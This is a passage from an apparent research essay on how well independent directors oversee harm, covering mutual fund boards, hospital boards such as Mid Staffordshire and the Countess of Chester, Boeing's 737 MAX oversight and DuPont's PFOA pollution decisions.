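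Where directors work outside the fund may matter more. Smith School of Business' *Are Board Directors Infectious Agents?* describes research by Calluzzo and Dong, who found worse governance at funds whose independent directors mostly had ties to the financial industry or to companies that treated shareholders badly. Directors with ties to well-governed companies were associated with better governance. Calluzzo thinks directors carry habits from one organization to another. But an adviser that wants a lenient board could also seek out lenient directors, in which case the choice of directors would be a result of the fund's poor governance.

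### The trading scandals of 2003

Fees are public, so they can't show whether directors notice hidden problems. The trading scandals, which involved a weakness in how funds set their prices, are more informative. An American fund that owns Japanese shares calculates its price at 4 p.m. in New York, many hours after the Tokyo market has closed. If good news arrives in between, a trader can buy the fund at the old price and sell after share prices in Tokyo rise.

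For example, suppose a fund has $100 million in assets and 10 million shares, which it prices at $10 each. Good news then raises the assets' true value to $102 million. A trader buys a million new shares for $10 million. The next day the fund has $112 million and 11 million shares, so each share is worth about $10.18. The trader has made about $180,000. Without the trade, the other investors' shares would have been worth $10.20, so together they have lost the same amount.

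Zitzewitz (2003), in *Who Cares About Shareholders?*, estimated that traders could earn 35% to 70% a year this way in international funds. Long-term investors in those funds lost 0.56% of their money a year to this trading in 1998 and 1999, and 1.14% in 2001. Someone with $10,000 invested would have lost $114 in 2001, possibly more than the adviser's fee, and no statement would have shown the loss.

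Funds could stop this by updating stale prices before selling shares, but the vast majority chose solutions that only partly worked. *Who Cares About Shareholders?* also found that funds with more insiders on their boards, and funds with higher expenses, were slower and less effective at protecting investors. The result for expenses suggests that a board that is lenient about fees may be lenient about other things too.

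In September 2003, New York's attorney general, who had the power to demand documents, revealed that some advisers had secretly let a hedge fund exploit their mutual funds in return for other business. Some orders went through after 4 p.m. at the 4 p.m. price, which was illegal. The funds' directors had not exposed these arrangements.

Directors may be better at fixing known problems than at finding secret ones, which could explain why independence was associated with better protection against stale prices while Ferris and Yan found no link between independence and scandals. The industry knew about stale prices, so a director could ask what the adviser was doing about them. It was much harder to ask about a private deal between the adviser and a hedge fund. Ferris and Yan's result also depends on which scandals came to light, so it could miss a real benefit of independence.

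### Why directors almost never dismiss the adviser

Tufano and Sevick knew of only three cases in which a fund had ended its contract with the company that sponsored it. When a fund changes advisers, it is usually because the adviser wants to sell the business or hire another firm to do some of the work.

Fund directors may be reluctant to replace an adviser partly because many investors chose the adviser, not the board. Someone who buys a Fidelity fund wants Fidelity to run it. If the directors hired another company, investors might withdraw their money and force the fund to sell assets at a bad time. The directors would also have to replace the fund's managers, computer systems and sales network all at once.

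The cost of switching advisers weakens the directors' bargaining position even if they never intend to switch. If another adviser would run a $1 billion fund for 0.6% instead of 0.8%, investors would save $2 million a year. But if switching costs them $10 million, the savings would take five years to cover it. The current adviser knows this and has little reason to match the lower price.

Investors may also side with the adviser. In 1998 the independent directors of the Yacktman Fund fell out with its manager, Donald Yacktman, over his investment strategy. He called a vote, and the investors removed the directors. Their decision may have been sensible, but it is a discouraging example for other directors. A director who oversees dozens of funds for the same adviser risks losing all those seats in one dispute.

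### Do competition and negotiation keep fees down?

Doubts about fund directors go back decades. Sidley's *The Role of Independent Fund Directors* (2022) describes a 1962 report to Congress that found independent directors typically played a minor role in running funds. Warren Buffett made the criticism famous in his Berkshire Hathaway shareholder letter for 2002, where he complained that directors at thousands of funds rehired the same adviser every year, however badly it had done, and approved fees far above what they could have negotiated. Even an article from ICI, the fund industry's trade association, conceded that such criticisms were too numerous and important to ignore.

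Defenders reply that investors usually want the adviser rehired, and that unhappy investors can leave. Each withdrawal reduces the adviser's income, a pressure most corporate executives don't face. ICI (2010) pointed out that the cost of investing in funds had fallen by half in twenty years. Lancellotta (2018), in *Independent Directors' Stringent Oversight Contributes to Decline in Fund Fees*, gives directors some of the credit and notes that fees have also fallen at actively managed funds, whose managers pick investments to try to beat the market.

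It is hard to tell how much credit directors deserve for the decline in fees. Much of it came from investors moving to index funds, which copy a market index and cost less. If active funds charge 0.8% and index funds 0.1%, the average fee falls from 0.73% to 0.52% when index funds' share of the money rises from 10% to 40%, even if no fund cuts its fee. Active funds then have to lower their fees to compete, whatever their directors do. Competition does less for investors who don't pay attention to fees or would owe tax if they sold, and these investors most need a board.

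Buffett's criticism is probably right about dismissals but too harsh about everything else. Independent boards seem to help somewhat with fees, failing funds and stale prices, but the gains are modest even though fund directors have a narrow duty, a yearly vote and public prices to compare. A director trying to prevent a rare industrial disaster has none of these advantages, so there is little reason to expect independence alone to achieve more.

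### What the SEC wants to change

The SEC's 2026 proposals would make some of the directors' decisions more important and transfer others to someone else. The largest change concerns performance fees. A mutual fund that pays its adviser more for good results must generally pay it less for bad ones. The SEC's *Investment Adviser Performance-Based Compensation Modernization* (2026) would let more funds pay advisers a share of the funds' gains under certain conditions. The SEC (2026) argues that this would encourage advisers to offer ordinary investors strategies that are now mostly available through private funds.

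Robert Pozen, a former president of Fidelity Investments, and Emily Gee object that advisers would share in investors' gains but not their losses (*New SEC rules would fleece everyday investors to enrich Wall Street*, MarketWatch, 2026). In their example, an investor makes $10,000 on paper, pays a $2,000 performance fee, then loses $10,000 the next year and doesn't get the fee back. Like a share option, such a fee rewards gambles, so directors would have to judge how much risk it encourages, which is much harder than comparing fee percentages.

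The proposal on performance fees for registered investment advisers (RIAs) was still open for comment in October. *SEC quorum rule could fast-track RIA performance fee proposal* (Green, 2026) reports that a change letting a single commissioner act for the agency in some circumstances could speed up the proposal's adoption.

Another change would give independent directors more influence over investors' votes. According to MFDF, an association of fund directors, the SEC has agreed not to object to programs in which investors give standing instructions to vote for any proposal that all of a fund's independent directors approve. Investors can cancel these instructions, but few are likely to check each proposal, so more will depend on the directors' judgment.

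A third proposal would give directors less to do. Funds with the same adviser sometimes trade with each other, which saves on trading costs but lets the adviser favor one fund over another. The board must currently determine every quarter that these trades followed its procedures. WilmerHale's *Long Awaited SEC Proposal Would Restore Fixed-Income Cross Trading for Registered Funds* (2026) explains that the proposal would shift this oversight to the fund's chief compliance officer and again allow these trades in most bonds.

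The Independent Directors Council's *Recognizing the Important Role of Fund Boards* notes that a fund's compliance officer reports directly to the board and that the independent directors approve the officer's pay. Risk officers at some of the banks that did better in 2008 also reported directly to the board. However, many compliance officers also work for the adviser, so the directors would still need to make sure that the officer can report an unfair trade without risking their career there.

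## Hospital and nonprofit boards and the quality of care

A nonprofit hospital has no shareholders, so its directors cannot gain from a rising share price. In the United States, its outside directors, often called trustees, are usually unpaid volunteers. In England, where most hospitals belong to the National Health Service (NHS), the equivalent non-executive directors receive a modest fee. These boards oversee risks to life, and researchers can count patient deaths. Hospitals are therefore a useful test of whether directors with no financial stake, like those of the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, can protect people from harm.

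### How deaths and infections reach the board

Directors seldom see patients being treated. Most of what they know about the quality of care comes from a few pages of figures, often called a dashboard, that managers prepare for board meetings. The dashboard might compare deaths, infections, falls and drug errors with earlier months or other hospitals. The board may also receive summaries of complaints and reports on individual accidents.

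Infection figures are among the easier ones to interpret. Goeschel, Wachter and Pronovost (2010) discuss boards' responsibility for harms such as infections from central lines, the tubes that carry drugs into a large vein, in *Responsibility for Quality Improvement and Patient Safety*. Hospitals know how to prevent most of these infections, so directors can reasonably ask what went wrong each time one occurs.

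Deaths are harder to interpret, because many patients would die even with perfect care. A common measure is the standardized mortality ratio:

ratio = 100 × actual deaths / expected deaths

Statisticians use the hospital's own records of its patients' ages and illnesses to estimate how many deaths to expect. Suppose 600 patients die in a year when the records imply 500 deaths, a ratio of 120. Managers say that clerks have been leaving out some of the patients' illnesses. The clerks add illnesses to the records, the expected number rises to 600 and the ratio falls to 100, although just as many people have died. The changes could be honest or they could hide bad care. To find out which, somebody has to read the notes of the patients who died.

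Chance is a bigger problem in small units. A newborn unit that averages three deaths a year will have five or more in about 18% of years by chance alone. It will have eight or more in only about 1% of years, but in a country with 150 such units, about two would reach that count each year. A high count is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't prove that anyone did anything wrong.

### Chairs who overrate their hospitals

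Jha and Epstein (2010) surveyed the chairs of 722 US hospital boards for *Hospital governance and the quality of care*. Fewer than half ranked quality in the top two of six issues. The other five, according to HealthLeaders, were finances, operations, business strategy, patient satisfaction and benefit to the community. Only 44% said quality was one of their two main criteria for judging the chief executive (O'Reilly, 2009), and few reported any training in quality.

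Many chairs also overrated their own hospital. Among chairs of hospitals that performed poorly on standard measures of care, 58% thought their hospital was better than the typical American one, and none thought it was worse. A chair who believes this has little reason to ask difficult questions about the figures.

Hospitals did better where the board chair gave quality a high priority. But a chair whose hospital is known for good care may be more likely to call quality a priority, especially in a survey about quality.

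Jha and Epstein's later survey in England gives some reason for doubt. It reached 132 of 171 English chairs, who knew more about quality than the American chairs and spent more of their time on it. But they too greatly overestimated how well their hospitals performed, and the link between the board's involvement and the hospital's results was generally weaker than in the United States.

Directors may pay more attention to the quality of care when results are public. *Getting the Board on Board* describes interviews with board chairs and chief executives at 30 US hospitals. They knew very little about the Institute of Medicine's landmark reports on the quality of American health care, but they followed published quality scores closely.

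### Lower mortality where boards track quality

Jiang and colleagues (2009) asked chief executives and presidents at 490 US hospitals about specific board practices. They then compared the answers with how often staff gave patients the recommended treatment and with a mortality score adjusted for how sick the patients were. Lower scores meant fewer deaths. *The role of hospital managers in quality and patient safety*, a 2014 review of research on hospital leaders, reports the results.

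| Board practice | Mortality score with it | Mortality score without it |
|---|---|---|
| A committee for quality | 6.2 | 7.9 |
| A specific item on quality at board meetings | 6.5 | 8.6 |
| Strategic goals for quality | 6.6 | 7.9 |
| Judging executives partly on quality and safety | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| Reports to the board on corrective action after harmful incidents | 7.0 | 6.6 |

The first four differences were statistically significant and the last was not. Hospitals with a quality committee also gave the recommended treatment slightly more often, 83.8% of the time, compared with 80.2% at hospitals without one. Results were even better when a senior doctor from management sat on the committee.

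These differences are too large to be the effect of a committee or an agenda item alone. Otherwise, a hospital with 500 deaths a year from the conditions in the score could prevent more than 100 of them by setting up a committee. More likely, well-run hospitals have both good boards and good care, perhaps because they have more money or a better chief executive. Hospitals that adopt one of these practices probably adopt several, so it is also hard to tell which ones matter. The exception in the last row may be reverse causation, since a hospital with more harmful incidents has more corrective action to report.

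In *Hospital Board and Management Practices are Strongly Related to Hospital Performance*, Tsai, Jha and colleagues (2015) combined surveys of boards and of management practices at American and English hospitals to study the role of managers in connecting boards to patient care. Managers monitored quality better where boards paid more attention to it, and were better at setting targets and running operations where boards made better use of quality measures. Hospitals with better management practices in turn provided better care.

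A board could plausibly affect patients by making managers track the right things. But good managers could also influence the board, by producing clear figures on infections that are easier for it to discuss. Tsai and colleagues had no natural experiment that could separate the two explanations.

The wider literature has the same weakness. In *Hospital board oversight of quality and patient safety*, Millar, Mannion and colleagues (2013) reviewed 122 papers, most of them recent American work based on surveys at a single point in time. They found that the boards of good hospitals differed clearly from those of bad ones in giving priority to quality, setting measurable goals and having well-informed members. They also described the field as undeveloped and found very little detailed research on how regulators or published results affect boards.

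### Mid Staffordshire

Between 2005 and 2008, many patients at Stafford Hospital in the English Midlands received appalling care. Some families had to clean the toilets and clear away used bandages themselves, according to a summary of the first inquiry by the rail operator Network Rail. A second inquiry, the Mid Staffordshire NHS Foundation Trust Public Inquiry (2013), led by the lawyer Robert Francis, examined why nobody had stopped the poor care. Francis mainly blamed the board, although regulators and local health authorities had also failed to act.

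The board had plenty of warnings.

| Warning | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| A national inspection in 2002 found too few nurses | The chair, who arrived in 2004, did not know of the report while in office |
| An internal inquiry in 2005 found poor nursing on one ward and nobody senior checking basic standards | The chair discussed it with a colleague, but the board never considered it |
| Mortality was well above average | The board attributed this to errors in the records |
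| Patients and families complained, often about basic nursing | The board saw totals and broad headings, and the chair read no complaints |
| A Royal College of Surgeons review in 2007 called the surgical division dysfunctional | The chair only dimly remembered it, and the regulator assessing the hospital was not told |

The chair, Toni Brisby, believed that non-executives should judge the chief executive's results and leave operations to him. She cited the 2003 Higgs review on the role of outside directors at British companies, which the NHS had adopted for its own boards. The NHS guidance told boards to stay out of the detail, but it also warned that too many were out of touch with the people treating patients, and told them to make sure their decisions were working.

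By treating the report as an operational matter, Brisby kept from the board the evidence it needed to judge the chief executive. She had a point, since part-time directors can't run a ward, but reading a report on one is very different, and according to the report the problem extended to the top of the organization.

The board was also focused on balancing the hospital's budget and winning foundation status, which gives an NHS hospital more freedom from government. It cut staff in 2006 and 2007, although the director of nursing already believed there were too few nurses. Brisby said it was crucial to her that the cuts did not harm patients, but the inquiry found no sign that the board had examined any assessment of the risk. The hospital won foundation status in early 2008. Within weeks, a review of nursing showed that the hospital should have been spending more on nurses, and the health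 care regulator opened an investigation.

None of the directors owned shares or stood to profit from the cuts. Directors without a financial stake can still put money first if they and the government measure success by the budget.

Francis describes Brisby as honest and well intentioned, but says she lacked insight into how serious the problems were. She readily pointed out weaknesses in the evidence of bad care, but did not insist on good evidence that care was safe. Such evidence would have been hard to get from her colleagues. The medical director knew in 2006 that the hospital's system for checking clinical standards was ineffective. In December 2007, the regulator asked how the hospital protected quality from financial cuts. The director of nursing replied that quality drove the hospital's business, and the medical director apparently did not object.

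Brisby still thought in 2011 that the outcry was unjustified, and told the inquiry that similar things happened in nearly all hospitals. If she was right about other hospitals, her board may have behaved fairly normally, and the scandal is a worse sign about hospital boards in general than if one unusually detached chair had been responsible. Francis mentions that the chair of a hospital he visited after the hearings took a different approach and personally read every letter of complaint.

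### What the Countess of Chester board was told

The board of the Countess of Chester Hospital in northwest England heard a much more alarming warning. In 2015 and 2016, an unusual number of babies died or collapsed in the hospital's newborn unit, and senior doctors came to suspect a nurse, Lucy Letby. Courts later convicted her of murdering seven babies and trying to murder seven others between June 2015 and June 2016. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send possible miscarriages of justice back to the courts, is considering her case.

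At a meeting with senior directors on June 30, 2016, one doctor compared the situation to two notorious cases of medical murder, according to records described in the BBC's *Letby hospital boss accepts 'big personal failure'*. The board's chair, Sir Duncan Nichol, could not recall the remark. On July 14, another doctor told an emergency board meeting that the doctors' suspicions were the "elephant in the room".

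The board accepted the executives' plan, which did not include calling the police. Ham (2026) notes in *The strange omission in the Thirwall inquiry report* that one non-executive, a former head of a local council, objected to the proposal that Letby keep working under supervision. He took his concerns to the director of nursing, but the other non-executives apparently sided with the chair. The hospital did move Letby to clerical work that month.

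The directors then heard less accurate accounts. The hospital had asked the Royal College of Paediatrics and Child Health to review the unit. In September the medical director told the quality and safety committee that the reviewers had raised no immediate concerns, although they had called for an investigation of Letby. In January 2017, at a board meeting to which the doctors were not invited, he recommended helping her return to the unit. Nichol has called the doctors' absence a big personal failure. The hospital contacted the police only in May 2017, after a barrister advised the board to do so if the events were still unexplained.

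In September 2026, a public inquiry led by the judge Kate Thirlwall found "a complete failure" to protect babies in the unit (Pilling, Barlow and Payne, *'Complete failure' to protect babies from killer nurse Lucy Letby, inquiry finds*, 2026). Thirlwall concluded that nobody seemed to understand that a hospital must act on a suspicion of deliberate harm before anyone is sure of it. Three babies might have survived if managers and doctors had acted on their concerns, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Ministers vow sweeping NHS changes after 'devastating' report on Lucy Letby hospital* (2026).

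The attacks for which Letby was convicted had ended before the July meeting, so the most important failure for those babies was the earlier lack of action on the doctors' concerns. The board's own decisions delayed police involvement and could have put other babies at risk if Letby had returned to the unit.

This board had plenty of expertise. Nichol had once run the management of the entire NHS, the chief executive had trained as a nurse, and the medical director was a doctor. The non-executives also had more time than directors at most companies. Ham, who has served on several NHS boards, puts their usual commitment at three to four days a month, around eight times what Guay estimated for corporate directors. But the non-executives still relied on the executives' account, which left out the most important fact.

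Ham finds it strange that the Thirlwall Inquiry did not hold the board responsible, because the NHS governance code gives boards final responsibility for the quality of care. His claim that the inquiry's recommendations offer no remedy for failures of governance is less convincing. The inquiry's *Recommendations* call for non-executives to be trained to handle suspicions about staff and for boards to monitor the deaths of all babies and children. At every hospital with a newborn unit, a named person would report to the board on the data at least every six months, and immediately if the data showed a need for action. Managers would also have to act on a good-faith suspicion whether or not they believed it. This rule might have helped most at Chester, where the board knew about the suspicion but was not convinced.

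### Stolen money at other nonprofits

Financial losses are easier to count than avoidable deaths, and since 2008 US charities have had to disclose on their annual tax return any significant theft or misuse of their assets that they discover. A loss is significant if it exceeds the smallest of $250,000, 5% of the year's receipts and 5% of total assets.

Harris, Petrovits and Yetman (2017), in *Why Bad Things Happen to Good Organizations*, tested which charities report losses from theft. Reported losses were less common at charities that had audits, were monitored by lenders or government grant-makers, and used their own managers instead of an outside management firm. Auditors should uncover more thefts, so the true benefit of an audit could be larger than the study suggests. But lenders and government agencies may avoid badly run charities, which could explain part of the link between their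 monitoring and fewer losses.

Auditors, lenders and grant-makers check the organization from outside, and unlike trustees, they don't have to rely on the managers' account of where the money went.

### Changing the routine or changing the members

Outsiders already hold most of the seats on a typical hospital board, so hospital studies are weak evidence about the effect of independence itself. The best evidence on other aspects of board composition concerns doctors. *Clinicians on the board* (Veronesi, Kirkpatrick and Vallascas, 2013) found that English hospitals with more doctors on the board had higher quality ratings, with less support for adding nurses. Doctors on NHS boards are often executives, so this finding supports expertise more than independence. Stafford and Chester, though, both had a doctor on the board as medical director.

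Replacing the directors does not guarantee better oversight either. Most of the Mid Staffordshire board had joined because of concerns about the hospital under the previous directors. At Shrewsbury and Telford, a review of maternity care drew on evidence from 1,486 families. Constant change on the board was part of the problem there, according to a statement to the Thirlwall Inquiry. New directors need time to learn how a hospital normally runs before they can recognize anything unusual.

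The case for regular measurement and time on the agenda is stronger. Studies in two countries link these practices to better care or better management, and the practices take little time or money. A board of twelve that spent an extra hour a month on deaths and infections would use 144 hours of directors' time a year. If these practices caused just a hundredth of the difference Jiang and colleagues found, a hospital with 500 deaths a year would save about one life a year.

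Regular reports can still give false comfort. A governance expert quoted in the Chartered Governance Institute's *Ockenden review holds governance lessons for boards across the NHS* complains that boards examined in another 2026 review had received reassurance instead of real assurance. For *Hospital board oversight of quality and safety*, Millar, Freeman and Mannion (2015) interviewed ten people involved in English patient safety policy, and they stressed trust between boards and staff and the need to compare information from several sources. Chester's quality and safety committee discussed the Royal College's review, and its members could have asked the reviewers directly what they had found.

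## Harm to people outside the company

Economists call damage to people who are neither a company's owners nor its willing customers external harm, and the company doesn't pay its full cost. For example, a factory may pollute the water of a family downstream that has no dealings with the company and may not know about the pollution. Such harm is harder to count than deaths among a hospital's patients. Most research on boards leaves out external harm, and the studies that come closest mainly rely on ratings of how responsibly companies behave.

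### Ratings of corporate responsibility

Ratings of corporate social responsibility (CSR) cover how a company treats its workers, its neighbors and the environment. *Board-level governance and corporate social responsibility* (Hussain, Khan and colleagues, 2023) pooled 89 studies of boards and CSR. It separated disclosure (what companies publish about their record) from performance (how good the record is).

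| Board feature | Correlation with disclosure | Correlation with performance |
|---|---|---|
| Share of independent directors | 0.16 | 0.14 |
| A committee for social responsibility | 0.20 | 0.23 |
| Directors' expertise | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Directors' share ownership | −0.17 | −0.04 |
| Overall governance index | 0.34 | 0.02 |

Most board features predicted disclosure better than performance. Companies with a high score on an overall governance index published far more about their record, but their record was no better. Independence, however, predicted performance almost as well as disclosure. Its correlation with performance is larger than the correlations other meta-analyses found between independence and profits or misconduct, but it would still account for less than 2% of the differences in performance between companies.

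There are good reasons to doubt that independence causes even this much. The meta-analysis pooled simple correlations, which don't adjust for company size. Large companies tend to have more independent boards, and they also have more staff to write policies and answer rating agencies' questions. An earlier meta-analysis of 87 studies found a similar overall correlation of 0.13, which was slightly higher in data from companies' own reports (0.14) than in data from outside sources (0.11).

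Results also vary widely between studies, and reviewers sometimes disagree about what a study found. Hussain and colleagues cite Walls and colleagues (2012) as evidence that independent directors improve environmental performance, while others cite the same study as evidence that they make it worse.

A larger problem is that a company can earn a good rating while doing serious harm. *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?* (Shapira and Zingales, 2026) reports that the chemical company DuPont scored highly on environmental and governance measures in years when it was releasing a toxic chemical into its neighbors' drinking water. Neither the raters nor the neighbors knew about the chemical.

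### Pollution, injuries and recalls

Fewer studies measure specific harms, and many of them test a feature of the board other than independence. Kassinis and Vafeas (2002), in *Corporate Boards and Outside Stakeholders as Determinants of Environmental Litigation*, found that US companies with larger boards were more likely to face environmental lawsuits. Shive and Forster (2020), in *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms*, found that listed companies with larger boards emitted less greenhouse gas. Lawsuits and emissions are different outcomes, but the two results don't clearly show how large a board should be.

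Shive and Forster also found that private companies without private equity backers were less likely than listed companies to pollute and to incur penalties from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Listed companies generally need a majority of independent directors and private companies don't, so this finding doesn't fit the expectation that outside directors protect people who live nearby. But it is weak evidence about independence, because listed companies also face more pressure over quarterly profits.

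That pressure seems to make workplaces less safe. *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety* (Caskey and Ozel, 2017) found higher injury rates at companies that just met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than at those that missed them or beat them comfortably. Managers slightly short of a target can apparently close the gap by rushing workers or cutting spending on safety. Directors who judge executives by whether they hit the forecast may unknowingly encourage this.

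De Villiers, Naiker and van Staden (2011) found in *The Effect of Board Characteristics on Firm Environmental Performance* that US companies had better environmental ratings when their boards were more independent, and also when fewer directors had joined after the chief executive took office. The second result suggests that these co-opted directors are weaker monitors of environmental matters, as they seem to be of pay and performance. But the study relied on ratings, so it shares their limitations.

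Product recalls are hard to interpret because a careful company may recall more products than a careless one. *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions* (Wowak, Ball and colleagues, 2021) examined more than 4,000 recalls of medical products. Companies with women on the board recalled the most dangerous products 28 days sooner on average. They also made more recalls for minor defects, so counting recalls alone would make these boards look worse at safety.

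The evidence on actual harm is thin and inconsistent. In their large American study of penalties, Eugster and colleagues linked greater board independence to more violations. Reverse causation may explain that result, but no equally large study of actual harm has linked greater independence to less harm.

### What reached Boeing's board

In 2018, 12 of Boeing's 13 directors came from outside its management. They included a former airline chief executive and a retired admiral. That October, one of Boeing's new 737 MAX aircraft crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The crashes killed 346 people. In both, flight-control software that relied on a single sensor had repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down.

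Shareholders sued the directors for failing in their duty of oversight. In September 2021 a Delaware judge, Morgan Zurn, allowed most of the case to proceed. According to The D&O Diary (2021), she found that the shareholders had adequately alleged that the directors had no way of overseeing safety before the first crash and ignored warning signs between the two crashes.

Before the first crash, no board committee had the job of monitoring aircraft safety. The audit committee oversaw risk in general, but safety was not a regular item on its agenda or the full board's. Employees could report safety problems internally, but the company had no procedure for passing their complaints to the directors. Management reported to the board mostly on production schedules and sales.

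After the first crash, the directors waited more than three weeks before holding a call about it, and attendance was optional. In his messages, the chief executive treated the crash largely as a problem of bad publicity. In February 2019, a month before the second crash, the board decided to delay its own investigation until regulators had finished theirs.

This account comes from a ruling that had to accept the shareholders' version of events, although they had based it on many internal documents. In the *Director Defendants' Motion for Clarification*, the directors replied that the judge had seen only part of the record and that they expected the full record to support them. The case settled, so these claims were never tested at trial.

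Boeing's insurers agreed to pay $237.5 million, and Zurn approved the deal in February 2022 (Delaware Court of Chancery, *Settlement Hearing and Ruling of the Court*, 2022). The money went to Boeing, as it does in such suits. Fortune (2021) quotes Zurn as acknowledging that the passengers and their families were the main victims, but that the company and its shareholders were also victims under corporate law. Boeing also agreed to appoint another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and an ombudsperson to hear employees' concerns.

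*Boeing* (Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues, 2021) places the ruling among several in which Delaware courts found that independent directors might be personally liable after safety disasters. But the crashes had cost Boeing about $22.5 billion by 2020, according to Quimbee's *In re Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*, and the settlement, paid by insurers, recovered only about 1% of that.

Those losses make Boeing's board an unusually clear example of inattention. Even directors who cared only about the share price had good reason to prevent a crash. Boeing's directors' independence from management didn't help, because they neither requested nor received regular information about safety.

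It is harder to say whether a safety committee would have saved the passengers. Many manufacturers without one have never had such a disaster, and a committee might have accepted management's assurances about the software. Boeing's board created a safety committee in 2019, but a panel still blew out of a Boeing plane in January 2024, which led to the later, unsuccessful suit.

### When polluting pays

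From 1951 to 2013, DuPont used a chemical called PFOA to make Teflon, the nonstick coating. PFOA is toxic, doesn't break down in nature and builds up in human blood. By 2003 the company's plant in West Virginia had released more than 1.7 million pounds of it into the air, the ground and the Ohio River. Shapira and Zingales used internal documents from lawsuits to reconstruct what DuPont's managers knew and what their decisions were worth to shareholders.

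DuPont made its most important decision about PFOA in May 1984, when the heads of nine business units met to choose between giving up the chemical, burning the waste in an incinerator, and carrying on as before. By then, the company's scientists had known for years that PFOA was toxic. In 1981 the company had found it in the umbilical cord blood of babies born to workers at the plant, and two of the seven babies it monitored had birth defects. Employees had then quietly collected samples of local tap water, which contained PFOA.

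The medical and legal departments favored giving it up, but the managers estimated that this would put $100 million to $200 million of annual profit at risk. The incinerator would have cost $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run, which had a present value of $18.8 million in 1984. The managers chose to continue without the incinerator, and production more than doubled.

This choice was terrible for society. Shapira and Zingales estimate that the resulting illness cost $369 million in 1984 dollars, nearly twenty times the cost of the incinerator. This estimate is cautious because it counts only six diseases among the 70,000 people in the most exposed water districts and leaves out environmental damage.

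The choice looks very different for shareholders, because DuPont paid so late. A dollar set aside in 1984 at that year's interest rate of 9.8% would have grown to about $22 by 2017. The table converts DuPont's main payments to 1984 values at that rate.

| Payment | Year | Amount | Value in 1984 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settlement with residents over drinking water | 2005 | $107 million | $15 million |
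| Health study and medical monitoring | 2005 | $350 million | $49 million |
| Settlement with the EPA | 2005 | $16.5 million | $2 million |
| Settlement of about 3,500 personal lawsuits | 2017 | $670 million | $31 million |

The total is a little under $100 million. Leaving aside any damage to the company's reputation, polluting was the cheaper option for shareholders if

chance of getting caught × $100 million < $19 million

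or in other words if the chance was below 19%. Shapira and Zingales think that the managers could hardly have put it any higher. When the EPA offered reduced penalties in 1991 to companies that admitted to unreported chemical risks, it received 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous fifteen years combined. DuPont's own case came to light only because a farmer's cattle died and his family found a lawyer who usually defended chemical companies and knew what to look for in their files.

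The payments have continued since 2017. In 2023 DuPont and two companies it had spun off agreed to pay $1.185 billion to US water suppliers over PFOA and related chemicals. Discounted to 1984, this adds only about $31 million to the total, which lowers the break-even chance from 19% to about 15%. The result depends on the unusually high interest rates of the time. At a lower rate, penalties paid decades later would have counted for more, but so would the future cost of running the incinerator.

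A 2017 version of the study, *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, ruled out bad governance as an explanation. The final version complicates that conclusion, because none of the documents shows the chief executive or the directors taking an active part, and they appear to have been uninformed. In addition, many of the outside directors in 1984 were former DuPont executives or represented large shareholders. The case therefore can't show how an informed and independent board would have acted.

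It does show that good information would not have been enough. Suppose the 1984 memo had reached a board of diligent independent directors who cared only about shareholders and put the chance of getting caught at 10%. They would have compared an expected penalty of $10 million with a $19 million incinerator and made the same decision as the managers. Many real directors would have refused, but out of conscience and at the shareholders' expense.

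Telling the board could still have helped indirectly, by creating a written warning that a plaintiff's lawyer might later find. If that had raised DuPont's chance of getting caught from 10% to 20%, the incinerator would have been worth its cost. DuPont's staff understood the danger of written records, and a company lawyer held workshops on how to avoid creating them. Shapira and Zingales want courts to use the duty of oversight to push such information up to directors, so that directors can't escape responsibility by not knowing.

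### Losses that stop at the company's value

Tougher penalties would have changed the calculation at DuPont, but a company can't pay more than it has. Under limited liability, shareholders can lose only what they invested, so they don't have to cover the rest.

Suppose a company is worth $10 billion and can start a project that adds $1 billion to its value. The project has a 1% chance of causing a disaster, and the company would have to pay for all the damage until its money ran out. The table shows average outcomes for disasters of three sizes.

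| Damage in a disaster | Average damage | Average cost to shareholders | Shareholders' net gain | Society's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million | $950 million | $950 million |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $110 million | $890 million | $500 million |
| $500 billion | $5 billion | $110 million | $890 million | −$4 billion |

With the smallest disaster, the company pays for all the damage, so shareholders want what is best for society. Once the damage exceeds the $11 billion the company would be worth, any further damage makes no difference to them. They would favor the project even in the last row, until the chance of disaster reached about 9%. Society should reject a project that could do $500 billion of damage if the chance is above 0.2%.

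The same problem discourages precautions. If the company could halve the chance of the largest disaster for $100 million, the average damage would fall by $2.5 billion. But shareholders would save only $55 million, so a board working for them should reject the precaution.

Gambles like this can harm both lenders and the public, but lenders can protect themselves by charging more interest or using the loan contract to forbid certain projects. People who live near the plant have no contract with the company and depend on regulators to act for them.

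Companies seem to respond to limits on what they can lose. In 1998 the US Supreme Court made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for cleaning up their subsidiaries' pollution. Akey and Appel (2021), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, used the ruling as a natural experiment and found that toxic emissions rose by 5% to 9% at the subsidiaries it affected. Lower spending on pollution control seems to have been the cause, since production did not rise to match. This is some of the best evidence that the problem is real, but it concerns ordinary pollution and the effect was modest.

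Executives may be more careful than the example implies, because after a disaster they would lose their jobs and might go to prison. But a shareholder-friendly board could make them less careful, as some bank boards may have done before 2008.

### Do diversified shareholders bear the harm anyway?

Most shareholders own shares in many companies, so a disaster at one can also hurt their other investments. For this reason, Armour and Gordon (2014) argue in *Systemic Harms and Shareholder Value* that share price is a poor guide for managers of banks whose failure can damage the whole economy. A gamble that raises the bank's share price may still make its shareholders poorer, because they also own shares in companies that a financial crisis would hurt. Armour and Gordon suggest exposing directors and officers of these banks to more personal liability.

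If this holds in general, a director could restrain a dangerous company and still serve its shareholders. How far it holds depends on who bears the damage. In the last row of the table, shareholders gain $890 million on average and the project does $5 billion of damage. Fully diversified investors would lose overall only if more than about 18% of that damage fell on other companies they own.

A banking crisis could easily pass that threshold, since much of the damage consists of lost business. PFOA probably would not, because almost all of the cost that Shapira and Zingales counted was illness and death among people in West Virginia and Ohio, which barely affects an index fund. Founders and early investors with most of their money in one company also have few other shares that could lose value.

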